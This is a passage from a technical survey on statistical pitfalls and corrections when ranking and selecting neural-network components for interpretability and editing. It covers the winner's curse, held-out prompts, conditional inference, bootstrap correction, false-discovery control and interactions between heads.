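They also simulated assigning refugees to 43 American locations, with employment chances set so that no assignment could beat a random one. Using an evaluation method from a well-known study, they still estimated gains of around 60%. They reused the same model or refitted it to bootstrap samples, so the simulation illustrates the size of the problem but doesn't test a clean split. It also doesn't show that the real assignment program fails, and the well-known study's team has since published estimates that don't rely on a predictive model.

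Bastani and colleagues add that splitting is sufficient when the list of options is finite and each option's estimate is unbiased. Exact patching of a fixed list of heads meets these conditions, but attribution patching doesn't, because it uses a straight-line model of the network, like the line in their example.

Researchers can rank components with gradients, but they must measure the chosen ones on the held-out prompts by actually patching or ablating them. If they plan to zero the heads, they should zero them in this measurement too, since mean ablation measures a different effect.

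### Correcting the winner's score directly

Researchers can't always set prompts aside, because they may have only a small benchmark or a published table with one average score per head. Several methods instead use all the data to choose components, then correct their estimated importance mathematically.

Confidence intervals that ignore selection can contain the true effect much less often than they should. Neufeld and colleagues simulated datasets with many candidates and computed an ordinary 90% confidence interval for the one with the highest score. The interval contained that candidate's true effect in fewer than 1% of the datasets when there were no real differences, in 78% when the differences were medium, and in 89% when they were large.

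Conditional inference corrects the winner's score using the distribution of scores it could have had, given that it won. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2018) derives this correction for normally distributed scores. If the errors are independent, the winner's score follows a normal distribution truncated below at the runner-up's score. The corrected estimate is the true effect for which the observed score would be the median of that truncated distribution. The ends of a 95% interval are the true effects for which the observed score would be at the 2.5% and 97.5% points.

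Suppose the winning head scores 0.58 with a standard error of 0.1. The ordinary 95% interval is 0.38 to 0.78. The conditional results depend heavily on the runner-up:

| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate | Conditional 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| 0.52 | 0.50 | −0.05 to 0.77 |
| 0.57 | −0.10 | −3.11 to 0.68 |

The correction is small when there is a clear winner and disappears as the gap grows, but the interval becomes enormous near a tie. A head with a very negative true effect would almost never score above 0.57, but if it did, it would almost certainly do so only barely. So a winning score of 0.58 is compatible with a true effect of −3. Andrews and colleagues note that the expected length of these intervals is infinite.

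The method assumes that the scores are approximately normal, that their variances and correlations are known or well estimated, and that the researcher followed a selection rule that can be written down, which excludes choosing by looking at plots. The exact formula depends on the correlation between errors, which matters for heads scored on the same prompts.

Hybrid inference limits how far the interval can extend. Andrews and colleagues start with intervals wide enough to cover every candidate's true effect at once with high probability. They then apply the conditional method, assuming that the winner's true effect lies inside its starting interval. In the example, with three heads and starting intervals at the 99.5% level, the final interval could never extend beyond 0.27 to 0.89, even in a near-tie. With 144 heads, the limits would be about 4.1 standard errors on either side of the winner's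 score.

In exchange, the hybrid interval gives a weaker guarantee. It contains the true effect 95% of the time on average over all the choices the researcher might have made, but it can do so less often for particular choices. Neufeld and colleagues illustrate this with a related method, the Bonferroni correction, which widens every interval to allow for the number of candidates. In their example, one candidate had a true effect of 4 standard errors and the others had none. The widened 90% intervals contained the winner's true effect 98% of the time overall, but when the wrong candidate won, they contained it only 81% of the time and the ordinary intervals never did.

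Neufeld and colleagues prefer conditional guarantees because, without them, the estimate is least reliable when the choice is bad. Claiming that a particular head matters requires a conditional guarantee, but an average guarantee may be enough to measure how well a routine for finding heads works.

Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, keep the conditional guarantee but change the selection. They draw a set of k at random, with probabilities that rise steeply with the set's total score, instead of always taking the top k. Because they know the exact probability of drawing each set, they can correct for the selection, and a near-tie no longer produces a sharp cutoff. In their simulation, standard conditional intervals for the top k were almost six times as long as theirs. The selected sets scored almost as well as the top k, and much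 better than sets chosen on half the data.

Bakshi and colleagues measure that loss in observed scores, though, so it differs from the regret used here, which is measured in true effects. They apply the method to the importance of a model's input features, which is close to component selection, but they don't test it on heads or neurons.

### Resampling the prompts or adding noise

Bootstrap bias correction repeats the whole selection on many resamples of the prompts. For each resample, the excess is the winner's score in that resample minus the same head's score on the original data. If a head wins a resample with 0.63 and scored 0.55 originally, the excess is 0.08. The average excess over a few hundred resamples estimates the winner's curse, and subtracting it from the original winner's score gives the corrected score.

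The bootstrap correction assumes that the resamples exaggerate the winner as much as the original sample did. They usually exaggerate it less when components are nearly tied. Two heads with equal true effects will almost always have different scores, and the bootstrap treats this difference as real, so the choice between them is easier in the resamples and inflates the winner's score less. For two tied heads with independent normal errors, the correction removes on average only 71% of the excess. In the example with 1,000 components and s = τ, it would lower the apparent effect of the top ten from 3.77τ to 2.23τ, still above the true 1.88τ.

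Some modified bootstraps handle ties better, for example by drawing smaller resamples. But Berman and colleagues found that the results depended strongly on settings such as resample size, and that some choices overcorrected.

Data thinning and data fission split the scores instead of the prompts. For a score θ̂ with a known standard error s, one draws a random number Z from a normal distribution with the same standard error and computes

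θ̂₁ = θ̂ + cZ and θ̂₂ = θ̂ − Z/c

Both estimates, θ̂₁ and θ̂₂, have the true effect as their mean. Their covariance is s² − s² = 0, so they are independent if the errors are normal. Researchers choose components by θ̂₁ and report θ̂₂. With c = 1, each estimate has a variance of 2s², the same as if they had split the prompts in half. With c = 0.5, θ̂₁ has a variance of 1.25s² and θ̂₂ has a variance of 5s², the same as if they had used 80% of the prompts for choosing.

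Thinning works on a table with one score per head, where sample splitting is impossible. But it needs normally distributed errors and the correct standard error, s. If the assumed s is too small, the two parts of each score remain positively correlated and some of the winner's curse remains. When heads share errors because they share prompts, the added noise must have the same correlations. Bakshi and colleagues group both methods with sample splitting because the methods also reserve part of the information for the estimate, which makes the choice of heads less reliable.

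### Which correction did best

Berman and colleagues compared these methods in simulated experiments with two options and between 20 and 100 people in total. They measured the gap between the options by Cohen's d, the difference in true means divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. For model components, that would be the spread of effects across prompts. They recommend the following:

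| Cohen's d | Least bias for the chosen option | Least bias for the best option | Lowest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Regret is always zero |
| 0.2 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Uncorrected scores |
| 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Uncorrected scores |
| 0.8 | Uncorrected scores | Uncorrected scores | Uncorrected scores |

Cross-fitting had little bias because it chooses components and measures them on different data, but its estimates varied more from sample to sample. Shrinkage and the bootstrap often had lower average squared error, which counts both bias and variation. When the gap was large, the uncorrected score had little bias, so correcting it mostly added noise.

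They also ran a simulation based on data from a commercial A/B testing platform. It had 2 to 10 options, and on average 82% of them had no effect. Cross-fitting again had the least bias with few options, while shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive as the number of options grew. Choosing by the uncorrected scores gave the lowest regret throughout.

A search over thousands of edges has far more candidates than any of these simulations. Many of those candidates probably lie close to the cutoff, as in the first rows of the table more than the last. A search in which a few heads have very large effects would resemble the last row.

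### Correcting an estimate and improving a choice

None of these corrections improves the choice of components. Bootstrap correction and conditional inference leave the choice unchanged, while splitting and thinning make it worse. Andrews and colleagues say they aim to evaluate a recommendation, not to improve the rule that produced it.

Confusing the two tasks can lead to bad decisions. In the near-tie above, the winner's conditional estimate was −0.10, while the runner-up scored 0.57. If the two heads have equal standard errors and nothing else distinguishes them, the winner is still slightly more likely to have the larger effect, so these numbers are no reason to ablate the runner-up instead. The estimate of −0.10 comes from a method that must be right half the time even for heads with very poor true effects that win by chance, and it is weak evidence about which of the two heads is better.

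A corrected estimate can still change what a researcher does. If an edit is worth making only when it lowers a harmful behaviour by at least 10 percentage points, a held-out effect of 4 points is a good reason to abandon it. A researcher could also measure 20 candidate components on the held-out prompts and keep the best 10. This would improve the choice, but those prompts would then have been used for selection, so the researcher would need new ones to get an unbiased estimate for the final 10.

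### Why fresh prompts suit this problem

Someone who can generate prompts from templates can use all their existing prompts to choose the components and then generate new ones to measure them, without making the choice less accurate. Clinical trials have a limited number of patients, so each patient used to choose a treatment leaves one fewer to test it on. Commercial experiments have a similar limit, since, as Chou and colleagues note, even the largest firms have a finite number of users to divide among many tests.

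The measurement also takes less compute than the search because it involves only the chosen components. Measuring ten chosen heads one at a time on 1,000 new prompt pairs takes 12,000 forward passes, including 2,000 to run the unmodified prompts, compared with 14,400 to patch every head of GPT-2 small on 100 pairs. With ten times as many pairs, a standard error of 0.1 falls to about 0.03. Using the 12,000 passes for the original search instead would add about 80 prompt pairs and improve the choice a little.

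The corrections that reuse the selection data are more useful when prompts are scarce. A benchmark has a fixed number of problems, a rare failure may appear in only a few dozen logged conversations, and measuring some outcomes requires a human judge or a long run of an AI agent. In these cases researchers face much the same trade-off as people running a clinical trial.

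## Selection rules that take the uncertainty into account

To choose components better from the same data, a researcher has to build each component's uncertainty into the selection rule, because correcting the selected components' scores afterward does not improve the choice. The right rule depends on what the choice is for.

### Means, lower bounds and upper bounds

If effects add up and the aim is to maximize the expected total effect of k components, the best rule is to choose the k with the highest posterior means. A component's posterior mean is its expected true effect given the scores. Shrinkage methods estimate this value.

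Other aims call for other rules. A lower confidence bound subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from each mean, and an upper bound adds it. In this invented example, each true effect has a 5% chance of lying below its lower bound and a 5% chance of lying above its upper bound:

| Head | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
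| E | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| F | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.63 |

Ranking by the mean picks head D, ranking by the lower bound picks E, and ranking by the upper bound picks F. Choosing E instead of D gives up 0.05 logits on average. That may be worthwhile for someone who needs an effect of at least 0.25, because D has a 7% chance of falling short and E has almost none. The upper bound suits someone deciding which head to test next. F is about three times as likely as D to have an effect above 0.6, and if its effect turns out to be small, the researcher has lost only the effort of the test. When all the heads are equally uncertain, the three rules give the same ranking.

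Researchers often compute a lower bound from the raw score instead of the posterior. This bound doesn't account for the number of candidates. Of 1,000 components with no effect, about 50 would have a 95% lower bound above zero. To keep the chance of even one such mistake at 5%, a researcher would have to subtract 3.9 standard errors instead of 1.64.

In pruning, removing something important is the more harmful mistake, so it makes sense to use an upper bound on importance. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2022), in *PLATON*, pruned language models during fine-tuning, when each weight's importance score fluctuates a lot because it comes from a small batch of data. They multiplied each weight's smoothed score by the recent size of its fluctuations and kept the weights with the highest products. With 20% of its weights left, BERT-base scored 83.1% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.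 The best of four other pruning methods scored 81.6%, and the unpruned model scored 84.6%.

The product of a weight's importance and its fluctuations has been compared to an upper confidence bound, but it behaves differently from a mean plus a margin. A weight with an importance of 1.0 and fluctuations of 0.05 gets a product of 0.05, while a weight with an importance of 0.3 and fluctuations of 0.3 gets 0.09. The rule would therefore prune the more important weight first, because its importance is steady. Adding the two numbers would instead give scores of 1.05 and 0.6, and the less important weight would be pruned first.

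### When the average effect is not the goal

Sometimes the aim is an effect of a certain size on every prompt. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) tested rules for choosing which heads to ablate so that the logit difference falls by a target amount t. The loss is the average of |Y − t| over prompts, where Y is the fall on a single prompt. Suppose the target is one logit. If ablating a set of heads lowers the difference by 1 on every prompt, the loss is 0. If ablating another set lowers it by 0 on half the prompts and by 2 on the rest, the average effect is the same but the loss is 1.

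Erramilli ran this test on the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, with a target of one logit. Each choice was among 30 sets of heads and changing nothing, which has a loss of exactly 1. Choosing by predicted average effect gave a loss of 1.093 on new prompts, worse than changing nothing. Choosing by predicted loss, using the same measurements, gave 0.891. When the target was half a logit, even choosing by predicted loss gave a loss 46% higher than changing nothing.

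In an earlier round, choosing by the true averages on the test prompts found the best set in only 3 of 30 cases, so more precise averages would not have solved the problem.

### How many prompts the right shortlist takes

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, derive a condition under which the m heads with the highest estimated scores are the true top m. Their score is the change in a head's direct contribution to the logit difference between two matched prompts. The theorem requires n independent prompt pairs and a noise scale ν, such that the errors on single pairs have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation ν. The argument has three steps:

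1. For one head, the chance that the error in its average score exceeds η is at most 2·exp(−nη²/2ν²).
2. For H heads, the chance that any error exceeds η is at most H times as large. Setting this to δ gives η = ν·√(2 ln(2H/δ)/n).
3. If no error exceeds η, a head that truly leads another by more than 2η also leads it in the estimates.

The shortlist is therefore correct with probability at least 1 − δ if the true scores at ranks m and m + 1 differ by more than 2η. Pythia-410M, which Li and colleagues studied, has 384 heads. With 100 prompt pairs, the gap between those two scores has to be about 0.88ν to guarantee a correct shortlist with 95% confidence. If the gap is 0.1ν, the same guarantee requires about 7,700 pairs.

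This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. With 100 pairs, 0.88ν is 8.8 standard errors. If the errors were normal and independent, and 12 heads all led the other 372 by the same amount, a lead of about 6 standard errors would be enough. Even then, a lead of 0.1ν would require over 3,000 pairs.

However, few researchers need exactly the right shortlist. If the true importances of the heads at ranks m and m + 1 differ by 0.1ν, swapping them lowers the shortlist's total importance by only 0.1ν. The same argument also shows, without requiring a gap, that with probability at least 1 − δ, no chosen head is more than 2η below the true m-th best.

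A researcher with too few prompts can instead report every head that might belong in the top m. By the same reasoning, the heads whose estimated scores are no more than 2η below the m-th highest estimate include all of the true top m with probability at least 1 − δ. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) applies a similar idea to a model's input features. It computes a confidence interval for each feature's rank and keeps every feature whose interval reaches the top k. The list may be much longer than k, which indicates that the data cannot separate the candidates.

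Li and colleagues' theorem covers only sampling error in the first ranking, not their later screening of the shortlist with interventions. Three of their four prompt designs produce the same prompts every time, so rerunning them adds no independent pairs.

### Filtering out edges with an unstable sign

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tried to improve circuits on the *MIB* benchmark by discarding edges with unreliable scores. They computed EAP-IG scores on 10 samples of prompts. Excluding edges with an average score near zero, 9.1% of edges changed sign between samples in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task, and 6.5% did in Qwen-2.5 0.5B on multiple-choice questions.

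Their filter draws 10 bootstrap resamples of the prompts and computes each edge's score on every resample. With μ for the mean of the 10 scores and σ for their standard deviation, it forms the interval

μ ± 1.96·σ/√10

and keeps the edge only if the whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold, on the positive or the negative side according to the sign of μ.

This interval is much narrower than a 95% confidence interval. The standard deviation across bootstrap resamples already estimates the standard error of the score. Dividing it by √10 gives the simulation error, which is how far the mean of 10 resamples is likely to be from the mean of infinitely many. A researcher could make this error arbitrarily small by running more resamples, without collecting new prompts. The interval extends only 0.62 standard errors each way, so with a threshold of zero, an edge with no effect would pass more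 than half the time instead of 5%.

The benchmark measures a circuit's quality in two ways, both based on a curve of how much of the model's performance the circuit reproduces as it grows. CPR is the area under this curve and rewards edges that help with the task. CMD is the area between the curve and perfect agreement with the full model, so lower is better. On the validation data, the filter alone improved CPR in all six combinations of model and task, but it improved CMD in only two. In the worst case, CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285.

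For CPR, Nikankin and colleagues chose a combination of the filter and integer linear programming, which searches for the connected set of edges with the highest total score. The baseline was a greedy search, which adds edges one at a time. The table shows the gain in CPR over that baseline:

| Model and task | Gain on validation data | Gain on test data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary | 0.247 | 0.016 |
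| Qwen-2.5, John and Mary | 0.334 | 0.243 |
| Gemma-2, John and Mary | 0.000 | −0.164 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.109 | 0.031 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 0.104 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2, science questions | 0.088 | −0.019 |

The gain was smaller on the test data than on the validation data in every setting, and the average gain fell from 0.147 to 0.024. The winner's curse predicts a fall, because Nikankin and colleagues picked the method by its validation results. But they chose among only a few combinations, so the curse is unlikely to explain the whole fall. The datasets probably differ too, since the greedy baseline for GPT-2 scored 2.93 on the validation data and 2.49 on the test data. For CMD, they chose a method that does not use the filter, and its gain was also smaller on the test data in five of the six settings.

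In early experiments, integer programming found sets of edges with much higher total scores than greedy search did, but the resulting circuits were hardly more faithful to the model. Nikankin and colleagues suspect this is because the scores differ from the edges' true importance. A more thorough search through noisy scores picks up larger errors as well as larger effects, so a better optimiser can make the total score overstate the set's importance even more.

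### Cheap scores first, real interventions second

A staged search scores every component using little compute, intervenes on a shortlist, and then uses new prompts to confirm those that pass. Kramár and colleagues used the first two stages, where the serious errors are initial scores that are wrongly low, because they keep important components off the shortlist.

Saturated attention is one of two common causes of low scores. A head divides its attention among earlier tokens with a function that flattens out near 0 and 1, so the gradient there is almost zero. If patching would lower a token's attention weight from 0.99995 to 0.12, the gradient at the starting point could predict a fall of only 0.0005. The fix is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the network, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

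The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect and its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total effect is 0.10. A gradient that overstates the indirect effect by 10% gives 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To reduce this error, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect stops the two effects from cancelling.

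They also developed a way to put an upper bound on the size of any effect the shortlist missed. They patch random subsets of the components outside the shortlist, compare the subsets that include a given component with those that don't, and find the smallest effect size they can rule out for all of these components. This takes much less compute than patching the components one by one, but it assumes that effects roughly add up.

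Random errors in the fast score can also remove many good candidates, and more precise measurements at later stages cannot recover them. Suppose a model has 784 heads, and the fast score equals the true effect plus a random error with the same spread as the true effects. A shortlist of 32 would contain only about 57% of the eight best heads on average. A shortlist of 100 would contain about 84% of them but require about three times as many interventions.

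Erramilli ran a full staged search on Qwen2.5-7B, which has 784 heads. The prompts listed three pairs, such as letters and colours, and later repeated one of the letters, so the right continuation was its colour. The search had these stages, each on separate prompts:

1. Rank all 784 heads by how much attention they pay to the right value compared with the two wrong ones.
2. Ablate each of the top 32 heads individually, and choose eight of them by a lower bootstrap bound on the effect, with at most two per layer.
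3. Ablate the eight heads together on 256 new prompts, and do the same with eight control heads from the same layers.

Ablating the chosen heads lowered the model's preference for the right value by 3.45 logits, compared with 0.17 for the controls. The winner's curse did not inflate this estimate because the prompts were held out. However, the estimate applies only to prompts where the unmodified model already clearly preferred the right value over the two wrong ones.

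The comparison shows that the eight heads matter, but not that they are the best eight. The controls were heads that attended little to the right value, and Erramilli did not compare the lower bound with a ranking by average effect. A head that prepares information for later heads might attend to something else, in which case the first stage would have dropped it.

### Spending the runs on close calls

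Exact patching and ablation need separate runs for each component, so researchers can save computation by no longer measuring a component once it is clear whether to select it. Statisticians study the choice of what to measure next as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machines a gambler chooses between.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) scored filters in image-recognition networks by their Shapley values. A filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image, and its Shapley value is its average contribution to performance when filters are added to the network in random order. This value reflects interactions between filters, but computing it exactly would take a number of runs that grows exponentially with the number of filters.

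One algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each filter's importance score. In each round, it takes new samples only for filters whose interval contains the current k-th largest score, and it stops when no interval does. On a network of 2,976 filters with k = 100, most filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples, while sampling every filter equally took around 100,000 per filter.

They also used the algorithm on Inception-v3, a network with 17,216 filters. Removing the top 10 filters lowered accuracy on test images from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same sampling rule to find important neurons in networks that learn a series of tasks.

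Adaptive sampling saves runs but adds a bias. A filter whose early samples happen to be high can clear the cutoff, after which the algorithm stops measuring it and keeps the inflated average. Low early samples can likewise cause a filter to be dropped too soon. Fresh data are therefore as necessary after an adaptive search as after an ordinary one.

Later methods focus more on the boundary between the top k and the rest. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier, 2025) describes SHAP@K, which repeatedly picks the pair of candidates whose confidence intervals overlap most, one from the current top k and one from outside it, and samples both. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) provides sampling algorithms that find the top k with a bounded error rate, and a test for whether an existing top k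 is reliable. Both papers are mainly about input features, not parts of a network.

Kolpaczki and colleagues also show that correlated errors matter for choosing the top k, because they partly cancel when one compares two candidates, but do not matter for the average squared error of the scores. It is therefore better to test two heads that are close to the cutoff on the same new prompts. Attribution patching gains little from adaptive sampling, because one backward pass scores every component on a prompt.

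### Keeping what is selected again and again

Another way to use uncertainty is to repeat the search on different subsets of the prompts and keep the components that it selects almost every time. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) deletes each prompt with probability p, runs any circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeats this many times. A component is certified as part of the circuit if it appears in more than a fraction f of the runs, and as not part of it if it is absent from more than a fraction f. Components that meet neither condition are left out of the circuit without being certified either way.

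The certified decisions provably stay the same, with high confidence, if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r prompts, where

r = ln(1.5 − f)/ln p, rounded down

With f = 0.95, r is 5 when p = 0.9 but 0 when p = 0.5, so the guarantee requires deleting most of the prompts in each run. With 100 prompts and p = 0.9, each run uses only about ten.

This makes the rule very strict. The average over a random tenth of the prompts varies around the full average by about three standard errors. If the cutoff were fixed, a component would have to exceed it by about 4.9 standard errors to appear in 95% of the runs. The rule therefore works like a lower confidence bound with a wide margin.

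In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than the uncertified ones, with the same or higher accuracy. However, the guarantee covers a change of five prompts, while a new sample would replace all 100. It also guarantees stability rather than importance, so it does not protect against gradient errors that recur on every prompt.

*CIRCUS* repeats the pruning with different settings instead of resampling the prompts. The settings have to differ in more than strictness, because if each one only adds edges to the last, the edges common to all of them are just the circuit from the strictest setting. The method adapts stability selection, a statistical technique that limits the number of false picks by resampling the data, but this guarantee does not carry over to a fixed list of settings.

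An edge's frequency was a weak guide to its effect (rank correlation 0.29), but the stable components did better as a group. On 20 prompts, patching the nodes of the circuit common to all settings moved the output toward the other prompt's answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 1.6 for the same number of nodes with similar attributed influence.

The required frequency also largely determines the size of the circuit. In the 330 Greater-Than circuits of Méloux and colleagues, 7 edges pass a threshold of 80%, 94 pass a threshold of 30%, and 231 pass a threshold of 10%.

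### Limiting the share of false picks

The false discovery rate is the expected share of chosen components that have no real effect. Suppose 50 of 1,000 components have effects large enough for any test to detect, and the rest have no effect. Testing each component at the 5% level would select these 50 and about 48 others, so almost half of the chosen components would have no real effect.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits this share to a chosen level q. It computes a p-value for each component, which is the probability of a score at least that extreme if the component had no effect, and sorts the components from smallest p-value to largest. It then finds the last component whose p-value is no larger than its rank times q/N, and keeps that component and all those before it. With q = 10%, the list in the example would contain the 50 real components and about 5 false ones.

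Researchers have seldom used such procedures to choose which parts of a model to change. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies Benjamini–Hochberg to 18 tests across six models and three kinds of intervention, but each test concerns a whole set of heads that the researchers had already chosen. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) comes closer, because it tests every edge in several published circuits. It compares the effect of removing each edge with the effects of removing reference edges, and corrects the p-values. Every edge was significant in a circuit for copying repeated sequences, but fewer than half were significant in a circuit for completing Python documentation. The test is useful for checking a finished circuit, but it cannot find edges that the original search missed.

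Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used false-discovery control to find features of Pythia-70M related to whether a film review is positive or negative. For each of 512 features, Enkhbayar generated a knockoff, an artificial variable with the same pattern of correlations but no connection to the reviews' labels. A regression then predicted the labels from the features and knockoffs together. A feature's score W is the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's.

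A feature with no connection to the labels is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features that lose by at least a given margin therefore estimates how many won by that margin through luck. In this case, 129 features beat their knockoffs by at least 0.158. The estimated false discovery rate is the number of losers plus one, divided by the number of winners, so at most 11 features could have lost by that much if the rate stayed within 10% ((11 + 1)/129 = 9.3%).

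The guarantee depends on knockoffs that match the real features, and Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a normal distribution. Sparse features are zero on most inputs (one of the top ten was active on only 5% of them), so the match may be poor. Enkhbayar also describes the other 75% of the features as noise or spurious correlations, but a feature can fail the test and still be relevant. The test measures only whether a feature is associated with the labels, so a researcher planning an edit would still have to intervene on the 129 selected features to see whether changing them changes the model's output.

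Even with intervention effects, controlling false discoveries in tests against zero doesn't show which effects are large enough to matter. In a network where most components influence the output slightly, enough prompts would make nearly all of them statistically significant. A researcher who wants components worth changing should instead test whether each effect exceeds a useful minimum, such as 0.1 logits.

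## From single scores to editing or ablating a set

The highest-scoring components may not be the best set to ablate, even when the scores contain no sampling error. Suppose a researcher wants to lower a logit difference as far as possible by ablating two heads. Ablating head A alone lowers it by 1.0, head B alone by 1.0 and head C alone by 0.6. A and B have the highest scores, but if B only passes on what it receives from A, ablating both lowers the difference by only 1.0, while ablating A and C lowers it by 1.6.

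A score can also be exact but measure something other than the planned intervention, which is a problem even for someone changing a single component.

### Scores that measure something else

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that a layer's causal tracing score had almost no relation to how well editing a fact at that layer worked. Causal tracing adds noise to the words that name the subject of a fact, restores the normal activations at one layer, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. Researchers had used these scores to decide which MLP layers to edit. Tracing locates where information about the fact passes through the network, but an edit can overwrite the answer somewhere else.

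Later work found similar gaps for other scores. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, studied two reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers and whose ratings are used to train it. Each model has 64 components, one attention and one MLP component in each of its 32 layers. Nadaf compared each component's direct contribution to the reward with the change in reward after patching that component's output from a worse answer into a better one. The direct contribution is the part of the reward that comes straight from the component's output. Nadaf calls it attribution, but unlike attribution patching, it doesn't use gradients.

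The rankings of components by direct contribution and by patching effect were almost unrelated. Nadaf tested two models on helpfulness, correctness and safety, and the rank correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.13, averaging −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other. On helpfulness, the last three MLP layers of the first model had the largest direct contributions, but patching had the largest effects in the first two layers.

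Part of this disagreement is expected, because patching an early layer changes the input to every later one, and a direct contribution doesn't include those later effects. Nadaf explains the small patching effects of the late MLP layers by redundancy, where parallel paths make up for the loss. That is hard to believe for the last MLP layer, since no layer comes after it. That layer may contribute about the same amount to both answers, so swapping its output changes little. Nadaf also used only one pair of answers for each correlation, so averages over many pairs could agree better.

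Researchers often rank sparse-autoencoder features by how closely their activity correlates with a behaviour on ordinary prompts, then ablate the top features or steer by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested this approach in four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. It regressed the log-probability of the answer on each feature's activity and treated the slope as a prediction of the effect of steering. For the features with the largest slopes, the slope was typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect of steering by a small step. Gradient estimates matched the measured effects of steering almost exactly.

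Suppose two activations are always equal on ordinary prompts, but only the second affects the output. A regression on the first finds a perfect correlation with the output, but steering it does nothing. More prompts of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because the two activations would still be equal. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Ordinary prompts show how the model responds to the combinations of activations that occur on them, but steering usually produces other combinations.

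Ablation is more complicated because its size varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose a feature has an activity of 2 on half the prompts, where it doesn't affect the output, and 0 on the other half, where the gradient is 1. Multiplying the average activity of 1 by the average gradient of 0.5 gives an estimated effect of 0.5, but ablating the feature doesn't change the output on any prompt.

When Guo and colleagues ablated single features, gradients predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of the cases with an effect, while the regression did so in only 17% to 35%. They counted a prediction of zero as a miss, so the low rate doesn't mean that the regression usually predicted the opposite sign. The regression used only a feature's activity at the last token, so it predicted no effect for features that are active only earlier in the prompt.

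The mismatch also leads to worse choices. Given a list of candidate features, ranking them by gradient put the one with the largest steering effect first in 16 of 28 comparisons. Ranking by the statistic that had produced the list did so in 3, and ranking by regression slope in 1. Sets of up to ten features chosen by gradient also had larger ablation effects on held-out prompts than sets chosen by correlation or slope, in every combination of model and task. However, when Guo and colleagues steered by five times a feature's maximum observed activity, the gradient estimate was off by more than half the actual effect for most features.

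### When effects do not add up

Two components are redundant if either can do the job alone. A component compensates for another if it changes its output after the other is ablated and makes up for part of the loss, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

Components can also depend on each other, like heads A and B at the start of this section. The table shows three ways in which two heads could jointly account for 1 logit:

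| How the heads work | Ablate the first | Ablate the second | Sum | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Both are needed | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Ranking heads one at a time will miss a redundant pair entirely, and if both heads in a pair are needed, it will list both when one would be enough.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, measured joint effects in a study of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-it to play three types of overly agreeable person, zeroed heads, and used KL divergence to measure how far the next-token probabilities moved. The effect of zeroing the top six heads together was only 17% to 24% of the sum of their separate effects. For two of the three types, this joint effect was about the same as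 the average effect of zeroing one of the six alone.

Jain and colleagues conclude that the heads compensate for each other. But heads that can replace each other should have small separate effects and a large joint effect, the opposite of the observed pattern. It seems more likely that the heads depend on each other or their effects cancel. One pair of heads in layer 22 fits cancellation, because zeroing both changed the output less than half as much as zeroing only the more influential one.

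With the top ten heads, the joint effect was 96% to 148% of the sum, so the result for six heads can't be assumed to hold for larger sets. These ratios are hard to interpret because, for small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. If two heads shift the logits equally and in the same direction, zeroing both gives four times the KL divergence of zeroing one, or twice the sum, even though the shifts simply add. A ratio above 100% is therefore weak evidence that the heads interact. The KL divergence also counts every change in the output, including changes that don't make the model less sycophantic.

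### Scoring components while others are missing

Ablating many components at once can build some of these interactions into the scores. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) does this with a method called COAR. Like the random-group search of Bair and colleagues, COAR ablates a random 5% or 10% of a model's components at a time and estimates each component's effect by regression. For an image classifier with 22,720 components, Shah and colleagues used 100,000 random ablations.

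These scores predicted the results of new random ablations better than the sum of single-component effects and several gradient methods did. Shah and colleagues then used the scores for editing, searching for components whose removal should improve the predictions they cared about. Their goals included correcting individual mistakes, making a classifier forget a class, and preventing errors caused by misleading text in pictures.

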